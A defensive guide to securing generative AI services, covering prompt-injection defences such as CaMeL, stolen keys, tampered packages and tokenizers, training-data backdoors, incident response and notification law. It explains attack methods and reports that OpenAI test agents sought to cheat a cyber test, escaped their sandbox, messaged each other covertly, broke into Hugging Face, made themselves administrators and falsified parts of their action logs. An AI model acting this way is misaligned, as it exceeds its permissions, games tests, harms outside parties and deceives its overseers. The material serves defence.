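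### What the NIST proof does and does not show

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every hostile prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had published the proof a month earlier in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements that the rules cannot prove.

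Vassilev assumes that prompts are strings of text and that everything an AI system or its guardrails do is computation. A policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A checker is a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The main theorem allows prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make a new one by adding harmless text to an existing one.

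The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". This is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt. Storing *n* in the program takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement.

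Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem does not establish this by itself. The unprovable truth is about the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is hostile, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. For example, a service that refuses every prompt is useless, but it has a very simple guardrail that no prompt can evade. A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of such prompts is finite, so a complete list of the hostile ones could exist in principle, although Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test every prompt.

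The practical conclusion is still sensible, but the experiments with adaptive attackers support it better than the proof does. Even if NIST's reading is entirely correct, the proof includes no method for finding a successful prompt and no estimate of how long the search would take. Guardrails also remain useful. Vassilev notes that updating them can stop prompts that used to work, and he wants organisations to keep searching for weaknesses until an attack costs more than attackers can afford. The proof does not apply to limits on what a service can do, so NIST advises organisations to limit the impact of successful attacks and prepare to recover quickly.

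### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

A second approach accepts that the model may follow hostile text and restricts what happens next. Its oldest form is least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier may send the company an invoice but may not order a payment, so the model that reads the invoice should only record its contents, and ordinary software should decide whether to pay. In the clinic, the application could limit the assistant to the patient whose record is open, so that a hostile letter could expose one patient's notes instead of thousands.

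Ordinary software can also check what the model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The set-up that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks used the application's own code to check each answer before the user saw it. Such a check suits secrets whose exact form the deployer knows, such as a password, but it would not detect a patient's history retold in different words.

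Human approval works if the approver has time to look and has information that the attacker cannot control. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval begin to agree to everything. If the payment agent asked an employee to confirm all of its 200 daily invoices from the model's own summaries, the employee would soon tire, and a hostile invoice could have shaped its summary. The company would do better to ask only when a payee or an account is new, and to show the account number from its accounting system next to the one on the invoice. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose similar levels of approval. An agent could read ordinary data freely, would need a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files, and would need strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

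A deployer also has to notice dangerous combinations of access. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta turned a broader version of this warning into its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
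- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. The payment agent has all three. The clinic's assistant appears to have only the first two, since it cannot send anything. Copilot also seemed only to answer questions, but EchoLeak worked because the page that displayed the answers could contact other sites. A deployer applying the rule has to count such hidden ways to send data out.

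An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads visitors' comments and edits the museum's exhibition texts has no private data, but a hostile comment could make it publish nonsense.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text without letting that text determine which actions it takes. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models: a privileged model that can plan the use of tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

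Suppose an employee asks the payment agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Hartmann. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, along these lines:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Hartmann")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
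```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number from the email and returns them in a fixed format. If the email also says "forward all invoices to this address", nothing happens, because the program contains no forwarding step and the quarantined model cannot add one.

With the two models alone, the email could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, and the program would pay it. CaMeL prevents this by tagging each value with its origin and with who may see it. These tags are called capabilities, and they give the system its name. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the account number's tag against a policy that the deployer has written, such as "pay only accounts from the accounting system". Because the number came from an email, the interpreter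 stops the payment or asks the employee.

Rewording an attack does not defeat this protection, because it does not rely on recognising hostile text. However, the protection depends on someone writing a policy for each tool and keeping it up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage this.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers usually measure CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. CaMeL's developers first reported that it completed 67% of the tasks, the figure Tallam and Miller repeat. Their revised paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Other teams have found a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* report reruns of CaMeL, as does *CapLite*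 (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which used 15 open models, most of them small.

| Rerun | Tasks completed for comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 60.8% (SecureClaw's own system) | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking tasks with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (CaMeL without policies) | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Xu and colleagues | 59.4% (no defence) | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |

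Each of these teams was presenting a rival to CaMeL, so it had more reason to tune its own system than to tune CaMeL. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall and caused the largest drop in performance on ordinary tasks on four of five models.

Some of the loss comes from weak models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one small model produced no working program in 68% of its attempts. The policies seem to be another cause, because GPT-5.2 completed far more tasks in the banking tests when the researchers switched the policies off. A strict policy forbids the agent from acting on untrusted information, but some tasks require it, as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file.

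In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. Writing the plan before reading the untrusted text is usually enough to stop these attacks, even without a policy. Policies matter for the remaining third, where the user's own task already calls for the tool the attacker wants.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on a typical task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. With the smaller models that Xu and colleagues used, which often had to rewrite faulty programs, CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens in total.

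Less strict designs leave the agent more useful. Progent checks every tool call against a list of permissions. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, and adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 7.7% of the time. However, the agent's own model writes the permissions, and when Xu and colleagues ran Progent on their 15 models, the permissions let through attacks on 14 of them. A company with a narrow task, such as paying invoices, can avoid this weakness by having its staff write the permissions once.

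### Where the separation fails

CaMeL stops hostile text from adding steps to a plan, but an attacker can still supply false facts to the existing steps. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this on agents using GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL, 25.0% with CaMeL's planning alone and 23.1% with its policies also switched on. The policies added so little because the software failed to keep the record of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted it. Repairing this fault should help, but a design with a strong guarantee still needs testing as a working program.

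An agent that operates a computer screen needs a plan with many branches, such as what to do if a window appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that an attacker can use a fake button to steer the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already allows.

Another weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent handled it as untrusted data, but then included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their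 tests, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this method, compared with 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 12.9% with no protection.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, restricts the agent more. It fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any outside text, and allows a recipient, amount or account number only if the user stated it in the request or confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 29.0% of their tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. CapLite does not control the wording of messages, so hostile text could still lead the agent to include a false statement in an email the user asked it to send.

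No design of this kind helps if the user tells the agent to obey the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker has replaced the file. The agent can either refuse all such requests or trust the file. The company with the payment agent faces the same choice whenever an invoice gives a new account number, and it can confirm the change by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.

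## Attacks on credentials, software and the model itself

Prompt injection works through text that a service is meant to read. Attackers can also steal the keys to a service's accounts, tamper with the software that runs the model, or interfere with the model itself. Most of these methods are older than generative AI, but a stolen key now gives access to expensive computing, and an agent's server often holds passwords for several other systems.

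### Stolen access keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge. Anyone who has a copy can use it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many model providers set no limit on an account's use and send the bill later, so the owner may not notice a theft for weeks.

Thieves often sell access through "transfer stations", gateways that offer popular models at a fraction of the official price and may use stolen keys to reach them. In cases that Unit 42 investigated, attackers added an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the owner stopped them. KPMG describes a three-person software team in Mexico that usually paid Google $180 a month. A thief used its key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. A default setting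 contributed to the loss, because it could let old, public keys for services such as Maps use Google's Gemini models. Deployers should therefore restrict each key to the services it needs, and recheck the restriction when a supplier adds new services.

A spending limit with an alarm is the obvious safeguard, but IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions thieves who spent past such limits. A thief could do this by stealing a developer's account and removing the limit, so the account that sets the limit should be separate from the one that runs the service. A limit also works poorly if the provider counts spending late. At $1,700 an hour, a three-hour delay costs about $5,000. Unit 42 recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that soon expire, and restricting which networks can use them so that a thief on another network can't.

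Some keys give access to data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and training data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey's employer sells software that finds such credentials, and the total includes many of little value. For example, the databases opened by one common type of login had a median size of only 2.8 megabytes, and many had names that suggested tutorials. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

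A deployer needs to know what each key gives access to. A thief who steals a clinic's key to a rented model may leave the clinic with a large bill, while one who steals a key to its whole retrieval store could read every patient's notes. The application can reduce this danger by requesting a short-lived token for each session that gives access only to the records the logged-in doctor may read.

### Exhausting capacity or budget

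An attacker can also send a service more work than it can handle or afford. They may want to demand a ransom, harm a competitor or simply cause disruption. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list floods of prompts, very long prompts and expensive loops of tool calls as methods. They call an attack on the budget "denial of wallet".

The museum's guide is an easy target because anyone may use it. Suppose the museum pays $2 per million input tokens. An ordinary question with its retrieved text comes to 2,000 tokens and costs 0.4 cents, while a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 20 cents. If the museum allows each phone 20 requests a minute, one phone sending such long prompts could cost it $4 a minute, or $5,760 a day. The museum should therefore limit tokens as well as requests. A limit of 4,000 tokens per prompt would cut the daily cost to about $230.

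A fixed daily budget would prevent a large bill, but an attacker could then shut out every visitor by using it up. Limiting how much each visitor can use makes this harder. When the budget runs out, the guide can still show a page of opening hours and ticket prices, which costs almost nothing.

Agents can overload a system without anyone intending it. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused an outage by overloading an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that investigators of the outage found the agents had also broken into the service. Deployers should limit how many steps an agent can take in one task and treat an unexplained overload as a possible sign of an intrusion.

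### Tampered packages and model files

Most AI software depends on free packages written by other people. If an attacker alters a popular package, developers install the malicious code themselves. On 30 April 2026, users of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, discovered that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that collected credentials. The code ran as soon as a program loaded the package. According to *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), people download the package more than three million times a month, and its maintainers quarantined the two versions within 42 minutes of their detection. Three million downloads a month is about 2,900 every 42 minutes, though not all would have been of the newest version.

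Deleting the package isn't enough, because the attacker may already have the keys. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advice to assume the machine is compromised, replace every credential it could reach, rebuild it from a clean copy and stay on version 2.6.1.

To prevent such an attack, a deployer can fix the exact version and fingerprint of every package it uses, and wait a week or so before installing routine updates. Other users will often find a malicious release in that time. Waiting would be dangerous when an update repairs a known security flaw, so the deployer needs a faster procedure for those updates, in which someone checks that the release is genuine and installs it the same day.

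Downloaded models carry a similar risk, even if their weights are unaltered. A model produces numbers, and a file called a tokenizer turns each number into a piece of text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this step. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) summarises three demonstrations by Divyanshu's employer, the security company HiddenLayer. Changing one entry in the file was enough to send every web address through the attacker's server, replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a second tool call to each one the model made. In the payment agent, the extra call could send the company's passwords to a stranger while the agent kept paying invoices as normal.

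These were demonstrations, not known attacks on customers. But the altered file looks like any other tokenizer, and in May 2026 HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner that could detect the change. The alteration also remains after a deployer trains the model further. An attacker might alter the tokenizer just to raise costs. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a changed tokenizer can double or triple the number of tokens the same text uses, which a deployer would see as a sudden rise in tokens per request.

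Holmes recommends digitally signing model files. The publisher calculates a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints, and the deployer's software refuses to load any file that doesn't match. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but the files may still be harmful, and an attacker can sign a tampered copy under another name. The deployer should check that the signature belongs to the model's original developer. It should also restrict what the model's server can connect to, so that a bad file that gets through can't send stolen data out.

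### Flaws in serving engines

An attacker who takes over the serving engine can read prompts as they arrive, change answers and copy the weights. In February 2026, vLLM, a widely used free serving engine, turned out to have a flaw that allowed this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker could run code on the server without logging in, by sending a link to a specially made video. One fault revealed where the server kept certain data in memory, and another let the video overwrite part of that memory.

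The flaw affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, but only on servers running a model that accepts video, as GitLab notes. The clinic's assistant reads only text, so the clinic could have avoided it by not offering a video model. Requiring a key would not have been enough, because the attack could take effect before the server checked the key. A deployer that needed video had to install version 0.14.1 or restrict who could reach the server over the network.

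A month later, vLLM's developers disclosed another flaw. For two kinds of model, the engine ignored a setting that forbids running code supplied with a model. *Last Week in AI Security* reports that version 0.18.0 fixed this, so deployers who had stopped at 0.14.1 remained exposed. A deployer should subscribe to the engine's security notices and run the engine in an isolated environment in case one of its settings fails.

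BlockJack is an attack on the table that links requests to cached data, and it works even when the customer's request contains no error. Wang and colleagues used Rowhammer, which induces errors in a server's physical memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A single wrong entry in the table let an attacker see parts of the victim's prompt on all seven models tested.

The attacker has to share physical hardware with the victim, so a small clinic is much less likely to face this attack than a stolen key. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of vLLM and another engine, SGLang, on 15 September 2026, and to the maintainer of a third, Sonar, on 24 September. The vLLM and Sonar developers confirmed it and proposed patches, which worked in the researchers' tests. The patches make the engine check that each piece of cached data belongs to the request using it, which slows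 the engine somewhat. A customer of an inference host can't install the patches, but it can ask whether the host has, or pay for machines that no other customer uses.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who adds text to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Training on far more ordinary text did not protect the larger models. An attacker therefore may not need to control a noticeable share of the data, which would be impractical for a model trained on much of the web.

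The backdoor in this experiment only made models produce nonsense. The experiment did not show that 250 documents could make a much larger model steal money, or that the behaviour would survive the later training a commercial model receives.

Only the model provider can check the original training data. The deployer can test the finished model, but will miss the backdoor unless a test happens to include the phrase that triggers it. The deployer controls any data it uses to train the model further, and should record where each document came from. It can also limit the damage by restricting the tools the model can use, as with prompt injection.

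Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also use "poisoning" for hostile documents in a retrieval store. These are easier to deal with because the deployer can delete them. If the model has learned the same text during training, the deployer usually has to replace the model or return to an earlier version.

### Memorised data and copied models

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and an attacker can try to recover them by asking the model to continue a text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that this is more likely for rare or repeated passages. Ayrey found a working Amazon cloud key in a public collection of chats, in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. Other people had copied the collection about 18 times, so the key would be repeated in the training data of any model trained on several copies. Ayrey found the key by searching the data, so the case doesn't show that any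 model reveals it.

A provider can remove duplicates and personal details before training. The clinic can avoid the problem for its own patients by keeping their notes in the retrieval store instead of training a model on them. The application can then check each user's permission before it retrieves a note. Once a note has influenced the weights, no access rule can reliably restrict it to the right doctor.

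An attacker can avoid much of the cost of developing a model by training a copy on an existing model's answers. Unit 42 warns that countries competing in AI can use transfer stations to do this. A transfer station also weakens the usual defence, a limit on queries from each account. If it spreads a million queries over 1,000 stolen keys, only 1,000 come from each key. Only the model provider can compare patterns across accounts. A deployer can still require logins and limit queries on its own service, but this mainly protects whatever it has added to the model.

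An attacker who steals a model's weights can run it without paying, remove its refusals, or practise attacks on it unnoticed. For a rented model, only the provider and the inference hosts can prevent the theft. They need to know where every copy is, which can be difficult even for a large company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 23 July 2026 the company locked down the weights of a group of internal models that had broken into other systems. Six days later, staff found another version still running. OpenAI was containing its own models rather than responding to a theft, but a company can't protect overlooked copies from theft either.

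| Attack on the model | What a deployer can do | What it must leave to the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Check data it adds, and limit the model's tools | Checking the original training data |
| Extraction of memorised data | Keep private records out of further training | Removing private and repeated text before training |
| Copying through answers | Limit use of its own service | Finding patterns across many accounts |
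| Theft of weights | Protect any weights it stores | Protecting the weights of a rented model, together with the inference hosts |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models that OpenAI locked down had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for a way to cheat, they found that other agents were using the same package service, and they began leaving messages in its cache.

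Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

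The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject flags obtained by cheating. Hugging Face, which could not see the agents' reasoning, had concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, so their account of the motive is better supported, although they had to rely on AI agents to analyse most of them.

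Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline. The agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They took over a program on an outside server and from there exploited the system Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets, first to read passwords and then to run their own code. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents opened five customers' datasets, apparently all connected with the test, and some records of searches.

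The SANS Institute points out that OpenAI ran the test with weaker restrictions on hacking than its products have. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt can reduce its models' tendency to break into systems during such tests more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a company's invoice agent might start attacking other businesses, but much stronger evidence of what criminals could do with comparable models and no restrictions.

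An attacker had already used an agent in a real intrusion. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes the case, which the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into a data-analysis program, and the agent then used stolen cloud credentials to reach a database and copy its contents, all in under an hour.

### What large numbers of agents change for defenders

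Many organisations install security updates on a fixed schedule, such as once a month, and respond to alarms only during office hours. Agents make both habits more dangerous. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took four hours and 53 minutes to go from first access to full control of a server. An intruder who entered the clinic's server at six on a Friday evening and worked at that speed would control it before eleven. If nobody read the alarms until nine on Monday, the intruder would have another 58 hours.

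On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI noticed that a server's operating system had a recently published flaw. They downloaded an existing method of attack, adapted it to that server and took control. A skilled person could have done the same, but agents can check every system they reach. A deployer should install fixes for critical flaws on internet-facing systems within hours or a few days, and disconnect a vulnerable function if it can't fix it in that time. IBM mentions that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was considering a shorter deadline for federal agencies.

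A fix may also block only one of several routes. Axios reports that OpenAI repaired the package service by 6 July and cleared the agents' message board, but two days later the agents had rebuilt the board in a different way. After a repair, defenders should test whether another method still achieves the same result. OpenAI now recommends using AI agents for such tests.

Updates can't repair flaws that nobody has reported, such as the one the agents first escaped through. Once one agent finds such a flaw, the others can use it almost immediately. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that one agent designed the malicious dataset upload and hundreds were using the method within hours. OpenAI concludes that organisations need several independent safeguards. For the payment agent, the server could be allowed to connect only to the bank and the accounting system,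 and the bank could separately enforce a daily limit.

Detection is less bleak because the agents used familiar methods, though at unfamiliar speed. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already check for these types of behaviour. Attackers still have to collect passwords, create accounts and move between machines, and each step can trigger an alarm. Hugging Face detected the break-in with a language model that sorted security alerts and linked several of them. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

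For some alarms, even a few minutes' delay is too long. If the payment agent tries to create an administrator account, software can suspend the agent's key at once and then call an employee. The agent has no legitimate reason to create such an account, so a false alarm is unlikely. For vaguer signs, such as an unusually busy evening, automatic suspension could interrupt the service too often.

Defenders also can't rely on an agent's own record of what it did. In about 7% of the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record by making it appear that they had run a different command. These falsifications were small tests and easy to notice, but a deployer should still have the application or the operating system record each action, and store that log where the agent can't change it.

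### Stopping an attack and recovering

If the company discovers that its payment agent has sent money to an unknown account, it should first switch off the payment tool, because another payment may be impossible to recover. It should then ask the bank to stop the payment already made. It should disconnect the agent's server from the network but leave it on, because turning it off would erase evidence in its memory. Staff can pay urgent invoices by hand in the meantime.

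The company then has to revoke every credential the agent could use. It should do this from a different computer, or the intruder may read the replacements. Replacing passwords may not be enough if the intruder has copied a signing key, the secret a server uses to create login tokens. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found such a key among files that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make themselves administrators again. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. Anyone with the signing key could have created more accounts, so a company in this position also has to replace the key and cancel all the tokens made with it.

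Before deleting anything, investigators should copy the logs, the server's disk and memory, and any files the intruder left. OpenAI preserved files from an outside account that its agents had used, and found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Four days after Hugging Face had made the incident public, this match helped the companies establish that they were both investigating it.

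A large attack can produce more evidence than people can read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. A deployer that expects to investigate attacks itself should test such a model in advance. A small clinic might instead make an agreement with a specialist firm.

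To restore a known state, the deployer rebuilds the service from copies it knows to be clean. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to the SANS Institute. For a generative AI service, the copies have to include the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieval store, as well as the ordinary software. If the deployer recorded fingerprints when it installed these parts, it can check which have changed. The retrieval store changes every day, so the clinic would restore a version from before the intrusion and review later documents before adding them. Otherwise, one hostile letter could restart the attack on the rebuilt service.

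### Whom to notify, and by when

The law may require a deployer to report an incident before it understands what happened. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Weekends count, so if the clinic learns at five on Friday afternoon that a stranger has copied patients' notes, its deadline is five on Monday afternoon. It can send an incomplete report and add details later. If the risk to patients is high, it must also inform them without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96, so a deployer should check which deadline applies.

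Other laws may apply to the same incident:

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in important sectors, including healthcare | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 hours, final report within a month of the fuller report |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Healthcare providers and insurers, to the people affected | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |
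| US securities rules | Companies listed on a US stock exchange, to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

The EU regulation requires a supplier that handles personal data for the clinic to tell the clinic about a breach without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in hours. The clinic can set one in the contract, such as 24 hours. It should also keep a list of the authorities, suppliers and police contacts it would need, somewhere it can open when its own systems are down.

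## Why safeguards should match potential harm, and where benefits count

The museum could protect its guide with almost every safeguard described so far. It could run the model on its own machines, have an employee approve each answer and pay someone to watch for alarms at night. But visitors would wait longer to learn the ticket prices, and the museum would have less money for its collection. The clinic, however, would be negligent if it protected patients' records no better than the museum protects its opening hours.

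Each generative AI service needs commensurate safeguards, meaning protection whose strength matches the service's harm potential and also reflects its benefits. Harm potential is how bad the consequences of a compromise could be, for the deployer and for everyone else. Lawmakers and professional bodies have adopted several versions of this principle, which differ on what to measure, whom to bind and whether to consider benefits.

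### How laws and principles word the rule

Section 3554 of title 44 of the US Code, *Federal agency responsibilities* (2014), makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" from a compromise. PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3554* reproduces the current text, which has the same wording. The rule binds only the federal government, but it includes harm from disruption and modification as well as disclosure, so it would cover a rewritten document or a service that stops working.

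Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more widely. Any organisation that handles personal data under the regulation, and its suppliers, must choose security appropriate to the risk. They have to consider how likely and how severe the harm to people would be, what current technology can do and what it costs. The article protects people's rights and freedoms, so money that a company loses to a forged invoice does not count towards the risk.

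Canada's privacy commissioners use a simpler measure. Under their principles, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, safeguards should match the sensitivity of the personal information. This works well for the clinic but poorly for the payment agent, which could lose a lot of money without revealing anything sensitive.

The G7 countries' voluntary 2023 principles for organisations developing advanced AI call for measures "commensurate to the risks", including protection against dishonest insiders. Committees of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, also adopted voluntary principles in June 2023. Under these, no high-risk system should run without adequate safeguards and broad agreement that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* summarises the ACM principles, along with a briefing from the same summer that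 calls for controls proportionate to the scope and scale of the risks a product poses.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The duty falls mainly on the "provider", the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer that builds its own application may therefore also be its provider. A system is high-risk because of its purpose, such as selecting job applicants, or because it belongs to a regulated product. The clinic's assistant might be high-risk if regulators class it as a medical device. The museum's guide and the payment agent probably would not be.

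The first of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The clinic still cannot wait until then, because the GDPR already applies to its patients' records.

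| Text | What sets the level of protection | Who has to follow it | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Code, section 3554 | Risk and magnitude of harm | Heads of US federal agencies | Agencies should reduce risk cost-effectively; no mention of benefit |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Likelihood and severity of harm to people | Organisations that handle personal data, and their suppliers | Cost counts; no mention of benefit |
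| G7 principles | Level of risk | Nobody (voluntary) | Encourage beneficial uses, but do not weigh them against security |
| ACM principles | Risk level of the system | Nobody (recommendations) | Benefits of a high-risk system should substantially outweigh harms |
| Canadian principles | Sensitivity of personal information | Nobody directly, though many points reflect binding privacy law | Use should be necessary and likely to be effective |
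| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Circumstances and risks of a high-risk system | Mainly its provider | No mention of either |

Of these texts, only the ACM and Canadian principles mention benefits, as a factor in deciding whether an organisation should use a system at all. None of the texts treats a service's usefulness as a reason to protect it less.

### Why protection should follow harm

Some compromises do far more harm than others, and safeguards cost money, slow a service down or make it less useful. An organisation should therefore put its effort where it prevents the most harm, which usually means protecting a service more strongly the more harm its compromise could do.

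Suppose a hospital runs a public information chatbot and an assistant that searches patients' records. A $10,000 measure would cut the yearly chance of a compromise from 10% to 5% on either one. If a compromise would do $20,000 of harm on the chatbot and $2 million on the assistant, the measure would prevent an average of $1,000 of harm a year on the chatbot and $100,000 on the assistant. The hospital should spend the money on the assistant. The choice would be less obvious if the measure worked much better on the chatbot, so the hospital has to compare how much harm each measure would prevent, as well as how much each service could do.

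One objection is that attackers can use a harmless service to reach a dangerous one. Suppose the museum runs its guide on the same server as its ticket office, and an attacker who breaks into the guide finds the password to customers' payment records. The guide's own data were public, but the break-in exposes thousands of people. The museum should have counted everything an intruder could reach from the guide as part of its potential harm, not just the guide's own data. It could protect the guide as strongly as the payment records, but moving the guide to a separate server with its own passwords would be cheaper.

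Some safeguards have little downside. Random padding hardly slows an answer, and setting a spending limit on an API key takes a few minutes. Every service should have measures like these, with no need to estimate harm first. Matching protection to harm matters for measures that take up staff time, such as human approval, or make the service worse, such as a system like CaMeL that leaves some tasks undone.

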